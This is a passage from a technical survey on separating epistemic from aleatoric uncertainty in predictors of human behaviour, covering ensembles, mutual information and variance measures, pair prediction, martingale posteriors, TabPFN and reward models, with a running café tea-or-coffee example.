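| Total uncertainty | 1.609 nats | 0.215 nats |
| Epistemic part according to the ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Aleatoric part according to the ensemble | 1.609 nats | 0.215 nats |
| True uncertainty about the person | 1.546 nats | 0.152 nats |
| True randomness of the person | 0.063 nats | 0.063 nats |

The ensemble's aleatoric figure falls by 87% after a single action, which would be impossible if it measured only the agent's randomness.

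Real networks never agree perfectly, but their remaining disagreement is about the average across customers rather than the individual customer. Suppose the café chain has 10,000 customers like Ana and trains each network on its own random resample of them. If the networks learn their data well, their predictions for a new customer's first order will vary by about half a percentage point around 50%. The resulting estimate of the epistemic part is about 0.00007 bits, while the true value is 0.714 bits.

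Ranking customers by how much the networks' predictions disagree can even put them in the wrong order. A regular with a long and unusual record may be unlike anyone in the training data, so the predictions may differ even though the customer's habits are plain. An empty record is the most familiar input, so the predictions for a new customer will tend to agree. A café that asked questions wherever the predictions disagreed would then question the regular instead of the new customer.

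The formulas work for any set of candidates. If one network were trained only on tea drinkers and another only on coffee drinkers, they would predict 0.95 and 0.05 for Ana, and the calculation would return the correct 0.714 bits. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the networks differ before interpreting their disagreement.

### Conflict and ignorance

Even when the candidates represent the right unknown, critics dispute whether mutual information is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues list properties they expect of any such measure. It should be greatest when every possible probability is equally plausible, and it should stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without changing width.

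Mutual information has neither property. If an observer knows nothing about a coin, so that its bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.72. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the observer knows much more, namely that the coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. The epistemic part also changes when the candidate biases shift by the same amount. It is 0.007 bits for Ben's two candidates, 0.45 and 0.55, but 0.021 bits, almost three times as much, for 0.85 and 0.95.

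Epistemic uncertainty should not fall when a belief spreads out around the same average, and mutual information meets this requirement. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the candidates. If the average stays the same, so does the total entropy, and the average entropy of the candidates can't rise because entropy is a concave function. Another criticism of mutual information, Wimmer and colleagues' statement that it can violate this requirement, is therefore mistaken. Their example compares two beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

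*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the coin that always lands the same way to show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose the café chain knows that a customer either always or never orders tea. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between candidates consider this the highest possible level. Those who define it by the number of candidates left consider it close to the lowest, because only two remain. For those who define it by distance from the training data, the level depends on how many similar customers the data contain.

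Disagreement is the more useful definition for deciding whether to ask a question. If the café knows only that the customer either always or never orders tea, learning one past order raises its chance of guessing the next one from 50% to 100%. If the customer's probability of ordering tea is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, one past order raises that chance only to 67%, and even perfect knowledge of the customer's habits would raise it only to 75%. Houlsby and colleagues originally proposed mutual information for choosing questions, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that this purpose differs slightly from their own.

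The criticism applies more strongly to the aleatoric part. When every probability of ordering tea is equally plausible, the customer's true randomness could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is only the average over those possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and can be wrong whenever epistemic uncertainty remains. A developer can at least also report the range of the individual entropies, which in the five-network example is 0.469 to 1 bit.

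They also question whether the two parts should add up at all. One might want total and epistemic uncertainty to both start at their maximum for an observer who knows nothing. If the two share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero for the sum to hold, even if the person acts at random. On this view, subtracting the epistemic part from the total gives at best a lower bound on the randomness.

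Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the images hadn't changed. When they shrank the images to as small as 3×3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even though accuracy fell sharply.

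The results also depended on the method. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes that were nearly square. The ensemble counted the added uncertainty mainly as aleatoric, which is reasonable because these shapes lie between the two classes. The Laplace approximation counted most of it as epistemic. For irregular polygons, which were not in the training data, the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble.

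### Combinations that a small ensemble can't produce

A small ensemble also limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are possible. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that with N predictions, some combinations can never occur, whatever the networks output.

If five networks are each completely certain whether a customer will order tea or coffee, the aleatoric part is zero. They can divide 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives an epistemic part of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. The epistemic part can take other values only if at least one network is unsure, and that network's uncertainty adds to the aleatoric part.

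The lowest possible aleatoric part for a given total occurs when all the networks but one are certain. If the remaining network gives one of two options a probability s, the aleatoric part is

−(1/N) [s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s)]

which is at most log(2)/N, or 0.2 bits for five networks. The impossible combinations all lie in the region below this limit. Christensen and colleagues prove the shape of the boundary for two options. For more than two, it remains a conjecture that their simulations support.

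The restriction matters most for confident predictions. Suppose four networks give a 100% chance that a customer will order tea and the fifth gives 90%. The average is 98%, and the total uncertainty is 0.141 bits, of which 0.094 is aleatoric and 0.048 is epistemic. No other five predictions with the same average have a larger epistemic part. With 50 networks, 49 could give tea 100% and one could give coffee 100%. The average and total would be the same, but all the uncertainty would be epistemic. For two options, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the average of five networks is above about 93%. For ten networks, the threshold is about 98%.

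A small ensemble also underestimates the epistemic part on average, because a few draws rarely cover the range of possible predictions. Suppose that networks drawn from the posterior are equally likely to give a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, so the true epistemic part is 0.714 bits. The average estimate is 0.357 bits with two networks, because half the time both give the same probability, and 0.585 bits with five.

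Christensen and colleagues use a jackknife correction, which repeats the calculation with each network left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias. The correction requires no further predictions but is only approximate. For predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, it raises the epistemic part from 0.425 to 0.518 bits. This brings the total to 1.09 bits, which is above the maximum of 1 bit for two options.

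In experiments on two standard image datasets, the epistemic share of total uncertainty grew with the size of the ensemble. After the jackknife correction, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat, so the shrinking bias accounted for much of the growth in the uncorrected estimate. Larger ensembles were also better at detecting images from three classes left out of training, whether they used the epistemic or the aleatoric estimate.

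Making the networks larger had the opposite effect on the epistemic share. Christensen and colleagues compared networks with between 4 million and 41 million weights. As size increased, accuracy improved, both kinds of uncertainty fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% for the largest networks. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and for confident predictions the aleatoric part has to be larger. They present this as one of several causes of the drop.

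A developer who compares the epistemic shares of two systems should therefore use the same number of networks in each. Even then, a smaller share in the larger system may partly reflect its confidence, and doesn't prove that the system has learned more about the people it predicts.

### The same ensemble as one model

The epistemic part can also disappear without any change in the predictions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, start from a loss that measures how implausible a model's predicted outcomes are under the true probabilities. For several networks, the expected value of this loss divides into three terms:

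expected loss = bias + disagreement between networks + average entropy of the networks

Under log-loss, the disagreement term is the mutual information and the average entropy is the usual aleatoric part. The bias measures how far the networks' average prediction is from the truth.

This division applies if the developer intends to use one of the networks and doesn't know which is best. If the developer instead treats the average of all the networks as a single model, there is no uncertainty about which network to use. The loss is the same, but it now consists only of the bias and the entropy of the average prediction. In the five-network example, the 0.425 bits of disagreement then count as aleatoric, along with the 0.575 bits of average entropy, for a total of 1 bit.

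Alamri and colleagues add a third case, in which the developer wants to know how the averaged model would perform across different training sets. The formula then subtracts disagreement between the model's members, treating it as useful diversity. They conclude that whether a quantity is epistemic depends on what counts as the model and which choices are still open, not on the formula alone.

If a predictor's supplier runs an ensemble but releases only the average of its members' predictions, the buyer gets a single distribution and can't tell from it how much the members disagreed.

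### When the model's error looks like human noise

Networks can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Suppose a customer orders tea on 95% of cold and hot days but only 5% of mild days. Half of all days are mild, a quarter are hot and a quarter are cold. The café's model takes temperature into account, but it is too simple for its prediction to fall over one range of temperatures and rise over another. The best such model ignores the temperature and gives tea a 50% chance every day.

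With enough data, five models of this kind will all predict 50%. The calculation then returns 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The customer's actual randomness is 0.286 bits, and the other 0.714 bits are the models' error. In terms of variance, the models' noise estimate is 0.25, which is the true noise of 0.0475 plus the squared prediction error of 0.2025 (0.45²).

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) identifies this as a general problem. Bias in the predicted average makes the noise estimate too high, and the usual epistemic measures miss this bias because they only measure how much the predictions vary. More data doesn't remove bias that comes from the form of the model. Alamri and colleagues' formula has a bias term that covers this error, but calculating it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has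 for real people.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a disagreement over what to call this error. Some researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it remains even with the best model of the chosen type, because more data won't reduce it. Others reserve the word for randomness that no model could predict from the same inputs, which is 0.286 bits in the example. Under the first definition, a developer may see a high aleatoric figure and stop trying to improve the model. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the two terms useful, especially for choosing training data, but they ask authors to state which definition they use and why they need the estimate.

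This mistake is especially likely in predicting human behavior, because people can easily seem unpredictable. Every member of an ensemble of Boltzmann models, for example, would have treated the repeated errors of Laidlaw and Dragan's *Overcooked* players as random.

### Variance for each option

Several researchers have responded to the criticism of mutual information by using variance instead. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) apply the variance formula to each option separately and add up the results if they need a single figure. The epistemic part is the variance of the predictions, which doesn't change when they all shift by the same amount. For tea, it is 0.0025 whether Ben's candidates predict 0.45 and 0.55 or 0.85 and 0.95.

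This answers one of Wimmer and colleagues' objections but not the one about ignorance, because variance, like mutual information, measures how much the candidates' predictions differ. The epistemic variance is 0.083 for a coin of completely unknown bias, but 0.25 for a coin known to always land the same way, when either side is equally likely to be the one.

A system can use the separate figures to choose what to ask about. Suppose one network gives a customer a 50% chance of tea, 45% of coffee and 5% of juice, and another gives 50%, 5% and 45%. The epistemic variance is 0 for tea and 0.04 each for coffee and juice. The networks already agree about tea, so it would help to ask whether the customer prefers coffee or juice. Sale and colleagues use the method in a similar way on medical scans. In one scan, an ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer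 and lymphoma, so experts could label more examples of those two diseases only. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), gives the example of a handwritten digit for which a classifier needs more images of 2s and 6s but not of 4s.

In practice, variance and entropy perform almost equally well. Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five networks to detect images of an unfamiliar kind, and scored each measure from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection. With networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895. With networks trained on photographs of objects and tested on house numbers, the scores were 0.761 and 0.760. The researchers say they didn't set out to show better performance. Grünefeld and colleagues use the same variance measures. *Uncertainty Estimation by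 Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) also uses them, with a more flexible alternative to the Dirichlet distribution.

Another proposed measure averages the differences between the predictions of every pair of networks. According to *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026), this measure is more sensitive to disagreement in small ensembles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble's size. The paper suggests a score that takes less computation and compares the gap between the two most likely options with the spread of the networks' predictions. This score ignores disagreement about unlikely options, which rarely affects what a system should do.

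Alamri and colleagues offer a different reply to the critics. In their framework, the measures differ because they come from different losses (log-loss leads to mutual information and squared error to variance), so a developer can choose between them by deciding which errors matter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise advises starting from the decision. But no choice of loss helps an ensemble of meta-learned predictors with a new customer, because its members make identical predictions and their disagreement is zero under every loss.

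## Recovering the split from a meta-learned predictor

A meta-learned predictor outputs a single probability for each possible next act, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble doesn't separate them either, because its members make the same predictions about a stranger. A developer can instead run the same predictor on a longer record of the person's acts. If one more act would change the prediction a lot, the uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing the person. If it would change nothing, the predictor is treating the uncertainty as noise.

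### How much one more act would change the prediction

Suppose a café chain trains one network on customers like Ana and another on customers like Ben. Both networks give a new customer a 50% chance of ordering tea. The developer then adds one imaginary tea order to the customer's empty record and runs each network again. If training went well, the first network now gives tea a 90.5% chance and the second gives it 50.5%.

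These two runs are enough to calculate the epistemic variance. If p(a | θ) is the person's true chance of act a, the probability of seeing a twice is the average of p(a | θ)² over the possible people. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

Var[p(a | θ)] = p(a) [p(a | a) − p(a)]

where p(a | a) is the prediction for a after one extra a in the record. The table applies the formula to the two customers and to the two species of random agents from the ToMnet experiment.

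| | Ana | Ben | Species with α = 0.01 | Species with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for one act | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction after the same act once | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.2025 | 0.0025 | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| Share of total variance | 81% | 1% | 95% | 6% |

The second row also gives the chance that two future acts match. For the random agents, this chance would be 0.20 if the acts were independent, so the species with α = 3 is only slightly more predictable after one observation.

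The formula assumes that both acts take place in the same situation and are independent once θ is known. As with repeated questions, customers who deliberately alternate can make the formula give a negative variance, and pairs of acts don't determine the split in bits.

Training the network to output a variance along with its prediction does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a noisy quantity and the variance of the prediction. They prove that the best possible variance output is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts. So the café could have a correct variance for its prediction of how much a customer will spend and still not know how much of that variance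 it could remove by learning about the customer.

### Predicting two acts together

A joint prediction is a forecast for several acts at once. Ana and Ben have the same chance of ordering tea on one day but very different chances of ordering it five days running, so only a joint prediction distinguishes them.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters for decisions with the example of a service that recommends two films to a user. The user is equally likely to be one of two types, and the service succeeds if the user enjoys at least one film.

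| Chance of enjoying the film | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type of user | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A service that ranks films by their average will recommend films 3 and 4, and the user will dislike both about 13% of the time. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, but almost every user enjoys one of them. The service can find this pair only if it predicts the two reactions jointly.

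Joint log-loss can also distinguish predictors that have the same log-loss on single predictions, which makes it useful for both training and testing. For customers like Ana, a predictor that treats every order as a coin toss and one that learns from each order both have a log-loss of 1 bit on the first order. On the first two orders together, the coin-toss predictor's loss is 2 bits and the other's is 1.45 bits. A meta-learned predictor trained on records of every length already minimizes this joint loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the predictions at each step. Its developer can therefore calculate the epistemic variance without new training.

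Other predictors need a change in their training data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) collects two independent responses to each input and trains a network to predict the first response, then the second given the first. The paper compares this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who knows the subject. The amount by which the first response improves the prediction of the second therefore measures the network's epistemic uncertainty. The paper's variance formula is the one above.

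Johnson and colleagues prove that if a network's predictions for pairs are calibrated, then its single predictions and epistemic variances are both correct on average over the inputs it doesn't distinguish. A small epistemic variance V therefore limits the prediction's error, because the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the predicted one at least 95% of the time. This bound is conservative, since for Ben it is 0.22, while his true chance of ordering tea is only 0.05 away from the prediction.

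The result covers errors that come from an overly simple network, which ensembles miss. In the previous section, five models too simple to use the temperature predicted a 50% chance that a customer would order tea every day and showed no epistemic uncertainty, although the customer picked the usual drink for the weather 95% of the time. Suppose the café instead records two orders from the same day and trains such a model on pairs. The two orders match 90.5% of the time, so even this model learns that if the first order is tea, the second has a 90.5% chance of being tea. The formula then gives a variance of 0.2025, which is exactly the model's squared error.

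### Pair prediction on human labels

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted by more than 50 people into one of ten classes. The network predicted the fraction of people who would choose each class. With so many labels per image, they could compare the estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error, which is seldom possible with human data. They then repeated the test with extra classes and scrambled pixels to make the network fit badly.

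| | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

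The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version while its estimate stayed the same. Pair prediction followed the error closely in both versions and was about as accurate as an ordinary network. However, the networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, which the researchers discouraged by adding a penalty.

These figures measure uncertainty about an image, because the two labels in each pair came from annotators picked at random. Suppose half of people always answer A to a question and half always answer B. Answers from two different people match half the time, as independent coin tosses would, so a network trained on such pairs will estimate zero epistemic uncertainty. Two answers from the same person always match, so a network trained on those pairs will estimate that all the uncertainty is epistemic. Measuring uncertainty about a person therefore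 requires both responses in each pair to come from the same person.

For long outputs such as sentences, Johnson and colleagues measure confidence with the ratio p(a) / p(a | a), which is 0.55 for Ana and 0.99 for Ben. If the pair predictions are calibrated, one minus the ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the network has produced a response the real process would never give. They trained a network on true statements about the digits of π, and the proportion of its statements that were false was generally slightly below this limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated network, and in rare cases it exceeded 10,000 because the sampled sentence was malformed.

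Another of their tests resembles the problem of Ben and the weather. Simulated experts crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch, and a network learned to imitate them from pairs of routes that shared the same patch. The network's input included the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, an ordinary imitator would have crossed the lake at random. A rule that rejected low-confidence routes kept only the paths around the lake, because the experts' routes varied with the patch, which was missing from the network's input.

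### Imagining acts until the prediction settles

One imaginary act gives the variance of the person's tendencies. To recover their whole distribution, a developer can add more imaginary acts. The developer draws the next act at random using the predictor's probability, adds it to the record, and runs the predictor again. After many steps the prediction stops changing, and its final value is one possible value of the person's true tendency. Repeating the whole process gives many such values, and their spread is the epistemic uncertainty.

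For a new customer like Ana, about half the runs settle near 0.95 and half near 0.05. For one like Ben, they settle near 0.55 or 0.45. The developer can then apply the entropy identity to the final values to get the split in bits, without specifying a prior or listing customer types. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker developed this approach, and the resulting distribution is called a martingale posterior.

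The runs of imaginary orders may need to be long. If every chance of a customer ordering tea, from 0 to 1, is equally likely at first, and the customer then orders tea five times and coffee five times, the exact variance of that chance is 0.0192. A run of 12 imaginary orders recovers only half of that variance, and a run of 100 recovers 89%, so a developer who stops early will underestimate how much the café could still learn.

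Long runs also take the predictor beyond the record lengths it trained on. Liu and colleagues found that the transformers in their experiments generalized much better to unfamiliar lengths when the input didn't mark each example's position in the sequence. They also warn that a transformer can be nearly optimal on data like its training data without doing Bayesian inference on tasks of a different kind. The same caution applies to imaginary records unlike any real one.

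### When imagined data changes the average prediction

The method depends on the martingale property, which requires that imaginary acts leave the prediction unchanged on average. For Ana, an imaginary tea raises the prediction to 0.905 and an imaginary coffee lowers it to 0.095. The two are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. A predictor without this property could become more confident that Ana drinks tea when run for longer, even without new evidence.

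In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models have the martingale property, meaning that their predictions stay constant on average as they generate more data. Language models are meta-learned predictors of a kind because they can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The researchers gave models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, data from simple random processes and had them generate more. Predictions could stay constant on average over short runs, but they drifted over longer ones. The martingale posterior also differed from that of a reference Bayesian model, and uncertainty didn't fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

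Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucination" because the model's own output changes its later predictions. In their example, a drug company is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and has a language model fill in the remaining 50 to help decide whether to end the trial early. The order of the patients shouldn't affect the result, but with a model that violates the property, it may depend on which patient the model fills in first.

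The violations occurred in certain settings, with models that are now several generations old. The experiments also used artificial data, so they don't settle whether a language model fine-tuned on human choices, such as Centaur, has the property, but a developer can't assume that it does. With real people, the order of choices can also carry information. If tastes drift, a good predictor should give recent choices more weight, so its predictions should depend on the order in which the choices were made.

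### Bounds from a few imagined answers

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, by Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), avoids long runs by asking for less. The method adds a few imaginary questions Z to the prompt, has the language model generate answers U, and measures how uncertain the model still is about the real question. The average remaining entropy is

E[ H[p(a | U, Z)] ]

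The entropy left after learning a few answers is an upper bound on the aleatoric part, because learning θ exactly would reduce the entropy at least as much. Subtracting this bound from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. The bound holds for any choice of questions, so the method searches for those that leave the least entropy.

For a new customer like Ana, the obvious imaginary question is what she orders on another day. The bounds approach the exact values quickly.

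| Imaginary orders | Upper bound on the aleatoric part | Lower bound on the epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.453 bits | 0.547 bits |
| 2 | 0.364 bits | 0.636 bits |
| 3 | 0.311 bits | 0.689 bits |
| Exact value | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits |

A system that uses the lower bound to decide when to ask can err only by failing to ask when it should, because the bound never exceeds the true epistemic uncertainty. But that guarantee requires the model to behave like a Bayesian observer, and Jayasekera and colleagues accept that a language model often doesn't. To compensate, they shuffle the examples in the prompt several times and average the predictions, so that order matters less. They also use the martingale property as a filter, discarding imaginary questions that shift the average prediction by more than a small amount.

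They report that the estimates behaved much like a Bayesian model's on artificial regression and classification tasks. On real language datasets, the epistemic estimate helped detect unfamiliar inputs and balance exploration against reward in repeated decisions. The repairs make the bound more plausible, but don't prove that it holds for any particular model.

### Reading ignorance from past updates

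All these methods need imaginary data. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) uses the real observations instead. It measures how much each past observation changed the prediction and uses this to estimate how much future observations will change it.

Let g_k be the predicted probability of tea after k orders, and Δ_k = g_k − g_{k−1} the change caused by the kth order. If the predictor has the martingale property, the variance of the person's true tendency around the current prediction equals the expected sum of all future squared changes. For many predictors the changes shrink in proportion to 1/k, because each order is a smaller fraction of the record. If a typical change is c/k, the squared changes after step n add up to about c²/n. The average of k²Δ_k² over the past estimates c², which gives

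V_n = (1/n) Σ k² Δ_k², with the sum from k = 1 to n

epistemic variance ≈ V_n / n

Suppose the customer with ten orders alternated between tea and coffee, starting with tea. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of tea goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2, then to 3/5, and so on in shrinking steps. The value of k²Δ_k² is 0.028 for the first order and 0.207 for the tenth, with an average of 0.142 over all ten. Dividing that average by ten gives an estimate of 0.0142, which is about a quarter below the exact value of 0.0192 because the prior dampens the early changes. After 100 alternating orders, the estimate is about 8% too low.

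The estimate also depends on the order of the record, though the exact variance here doesn't. Fortini and colleagues reduce this effect by shuffling the record at random before applying the formula. They also describe an alternative, U_n / n, which is n times the expected squared change caused by the next observation. This alternative again uses one imaginary act.

| Ten orders | Estimate from past changes | Estimate from the next change | Exact variance |
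|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee alternating | 0.0142 | 0.0148 | 0.0192 |
| Five teas, then five coffees | 0.0160 | 0.0148 | 0.0192 |
| Ten teas | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.0059 |

The estimate from past changes can be far too low for people with firm habits. In the last row, after ten consecutive teas, it is only about a quarter of the exact variance. The estimate from the next change is 77% of the exact value in every row, so it is the better choice for short records in this example.

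### Conditions and results on TabPFN

The formula relies on a predictive central limit theorem. For long records, uncertainty about the person's true probability is approximately normal, with mean g_n and variance V_n / n. Fortini and colleagues relax the martingale property by allowing the prediction to drift, provided that the expected future drifts largely cancel and shrink quickly enough. They call these requirements "signed conditions" because upward and downward drifts can offset each other. The sum of future squared changes in the prediction, multiplied by n, must also converge to a positive value.

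That last requirement sets how fast the changes shrink. The general theorem has a rate γ between 0 and 1, and the formula above assumes γ = 1. Two small transformers trained on coin tosses gave results consistent with the conditions for γ = 1, though one that had trained for only 600 steps still showed some drift. Neither met the stricter conditions of earlier theorems.

The main application is TabPFN, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers trained it on artificial datasets, so it can predict on a new table without further training. Fortini and colleagues generated tables from known processes with ten input columns and checked how often a 95% band contained the truth. A pointwise band has to contain the truth at a single point, while a simultaneous band has to contain it at every point on a grid.

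| Process | Band | 200 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Pointwise | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Linear | Simultaneous | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Dependent | Pointwise | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Dependent | Simultaneous | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| Poisson | Pointwise | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Poisson | Simultaneous | 48% | 62% | 96% |

The results come from 50 repetitions, so each figure is uncertain by several percentage points. With 1,000 rows, coverage is at or above the target everywhere, but with 200 rows some of the bands are far too narrow. Bands based on the next change are more reliable at 200 rows and often much wider at 1,000. Few systems that predict individual behavior have even 200 observations of each person, and deciding whether to ask matters most when there are few observations.

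Nobody has shown that TabPFN meets the conditions. Fortini and colleagues report that Nagler and Rügamer found violations of the martingale property in TabPFN, and that Ng and colleagues found violations of a weaker condition. Fortini and colleagues tested a still weaker one, but simulation noise made the results inconclusive. The same noise prevented them from testing the signed conditions on TabPFN or estimating γ. The coverage results are therefore evidence that the formula works on those processes, but they don't guarantee that it works on others.

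A more serious problem for deciding when to ask is that the formula gives low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. TabPFN assigns all the options similar probabilities there, and because past observations barely changed that prediction, the formula counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Fortini and colleagues suggest this could be useful in searches that should stay close to known examples, such as the design of non-toxic molecules, but it is wrong for a café. If a regular who has only visited on winter mornings comes in on a summer evening, the system would treat their order as random when in fact it has no data on them in that situation. The formula also can't estimate epistemic uncertainty for a new customer, who has no past updates.

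The method needs no sampling, but it runs the predictor once for every prefix of the record. With TabPFN, the total computation grows with the cube of the record's length.

### A distribution over character

A predictor can also output its belief about the person explicitly, as a distribution over goals or traits. A developer can then draw several candidates from it, run the prediction step on each, and apply the entropy identity. Each candidate represents a possible person rather than a possible network, so differences between their predictions reflect uncertainty about the person.

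Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet such a distribution, though their purpose was to make its embeddings easier to interpret. The agents were neural networks of three kinds, namely blind agents, sighted agents without memory and sighted agents with memory, and each preferred one of four objects. When the character embedding was an ordinary list of eight numbers, the researchers could find little structure in it. They replaced the list with a normal distribution q in eight dimensions and added a penalty to the loss:

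β KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is a standard normal distribution, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far q is from p. β rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. For 120 agents the network had never observed, two of the eight dimensions separated the three kinds of agent, and two others separated the preferred objects. The remaining four stayed at the standard normal. The network also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups, previously unknown to the researchers, that followed walls in opposite directions.

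The dimensions are informative, but their widths need not be the widths of a true posterior. This kind of training averages the log-loss over draws from q, which is the same kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues found to reward false certainty. Only the penalty keeps q from shrinking to a point. Suppose that moving one dimension of the embedding a distance x from its best value adds c x²/2 to the log-loss. The best variance for that dimension is then

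s² = β / (c + β)

If c is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 when β is 1 but only 0.10 when β is 0.01. A developer who chooses the smaller penalty therefore gets a belief seven times narrower from the same evidence about the same agent. If a dimension has no effect on the predictions, c is 0 and the standard deviation stays at 1 for any β. This fits the finding that the blind agents' preferred object stayed at its default, since such agents never act on that preference.

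Setting β to 1 wouldn't guarantee correct widths either. In standard variational inference, the loss measures how well the embedding explains the record from which the network inferred it. ToMnet's loss instead measures how well the embedding helps predict the agent's behavior in a new episode. A builder can use the widths to see which traits the network has learned something about, but should calibrate them before using them to calculate a question's value.

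### What researchers have tried on people

| Method | Extra work | Data used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | Two responses per input, or one extra run of a meta-learned predictor | Image labels from human annotators, statements about π, simulated routes |
| Martingale posterior | Many long simulated runs | Artificial data, for language models |
| Variational bounds | A search over imaginary questions | Artificial tasks and real language datasets |
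| Size of past updates | One run for every prefix of the record | Coin tosses and artificial tables, with two real datasets as illustrations |
| Distribution over character | A changed network and a penalty weight | Simulated agents |

Two of these tests involve data about people, and neither measures uncertainty about an individual. The image labels pool the annotators' answers. In one illustration, Fortini and colleagues use a survey of 753 married women to predict from family income whether a woman has or seeks paid work. The resulting bands look much like those from a textbook Bayesian analysis. Each woman appears only once, so the epistemic part is uncertainty about the participation rate at a given income. Even a perfect estimate of that rate would not show whether a particular woman's decision was firm or could easily have gone the other way.

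Laidlaw and Dragan's predictor of *Overcooked* players comes closer to providing what is missing. It adapts to each player, its test data contain many acts by the same person, and players often return to the same situation. The calculation with one extra act would need no retraining with this predictor, and what the player did on returning to the situation would show whether the prediction had moved in the right direction.

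## The split in reward models

The methods in the previous section need a predictor that takes a person's record as input, but a standard reward model takes only a prompt and a response. It learns from the pooled comparisons of many annotators, usually without data on who made each comparison. It therefore predicts what people in general prefer, and a developer has no user record to extend with imaginary choices.

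### Three comparisons at 50%

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer each one. Three different situations can produce this prediction. The responses may be equally good, so that every annotator chooses almost at random. The annotators may be divided, with half reliably preferring a brief answer and half a detailed one. Or the comparison may be unlike anything in the training data, such as two poems in a language no annotator could read, so the equal scores are an accident.

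| | Agreement if one annotator labels the pair twice | Agreement if two annotators label it once each | What would improve the prediction for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| Divided annotators | 100% | 50% | Asking the user |
| Unfamiliar comparison | Anywhere from 50% to 100% | Anywhere from 50% to 100% | Labels for similar comparisons, or asking the user |

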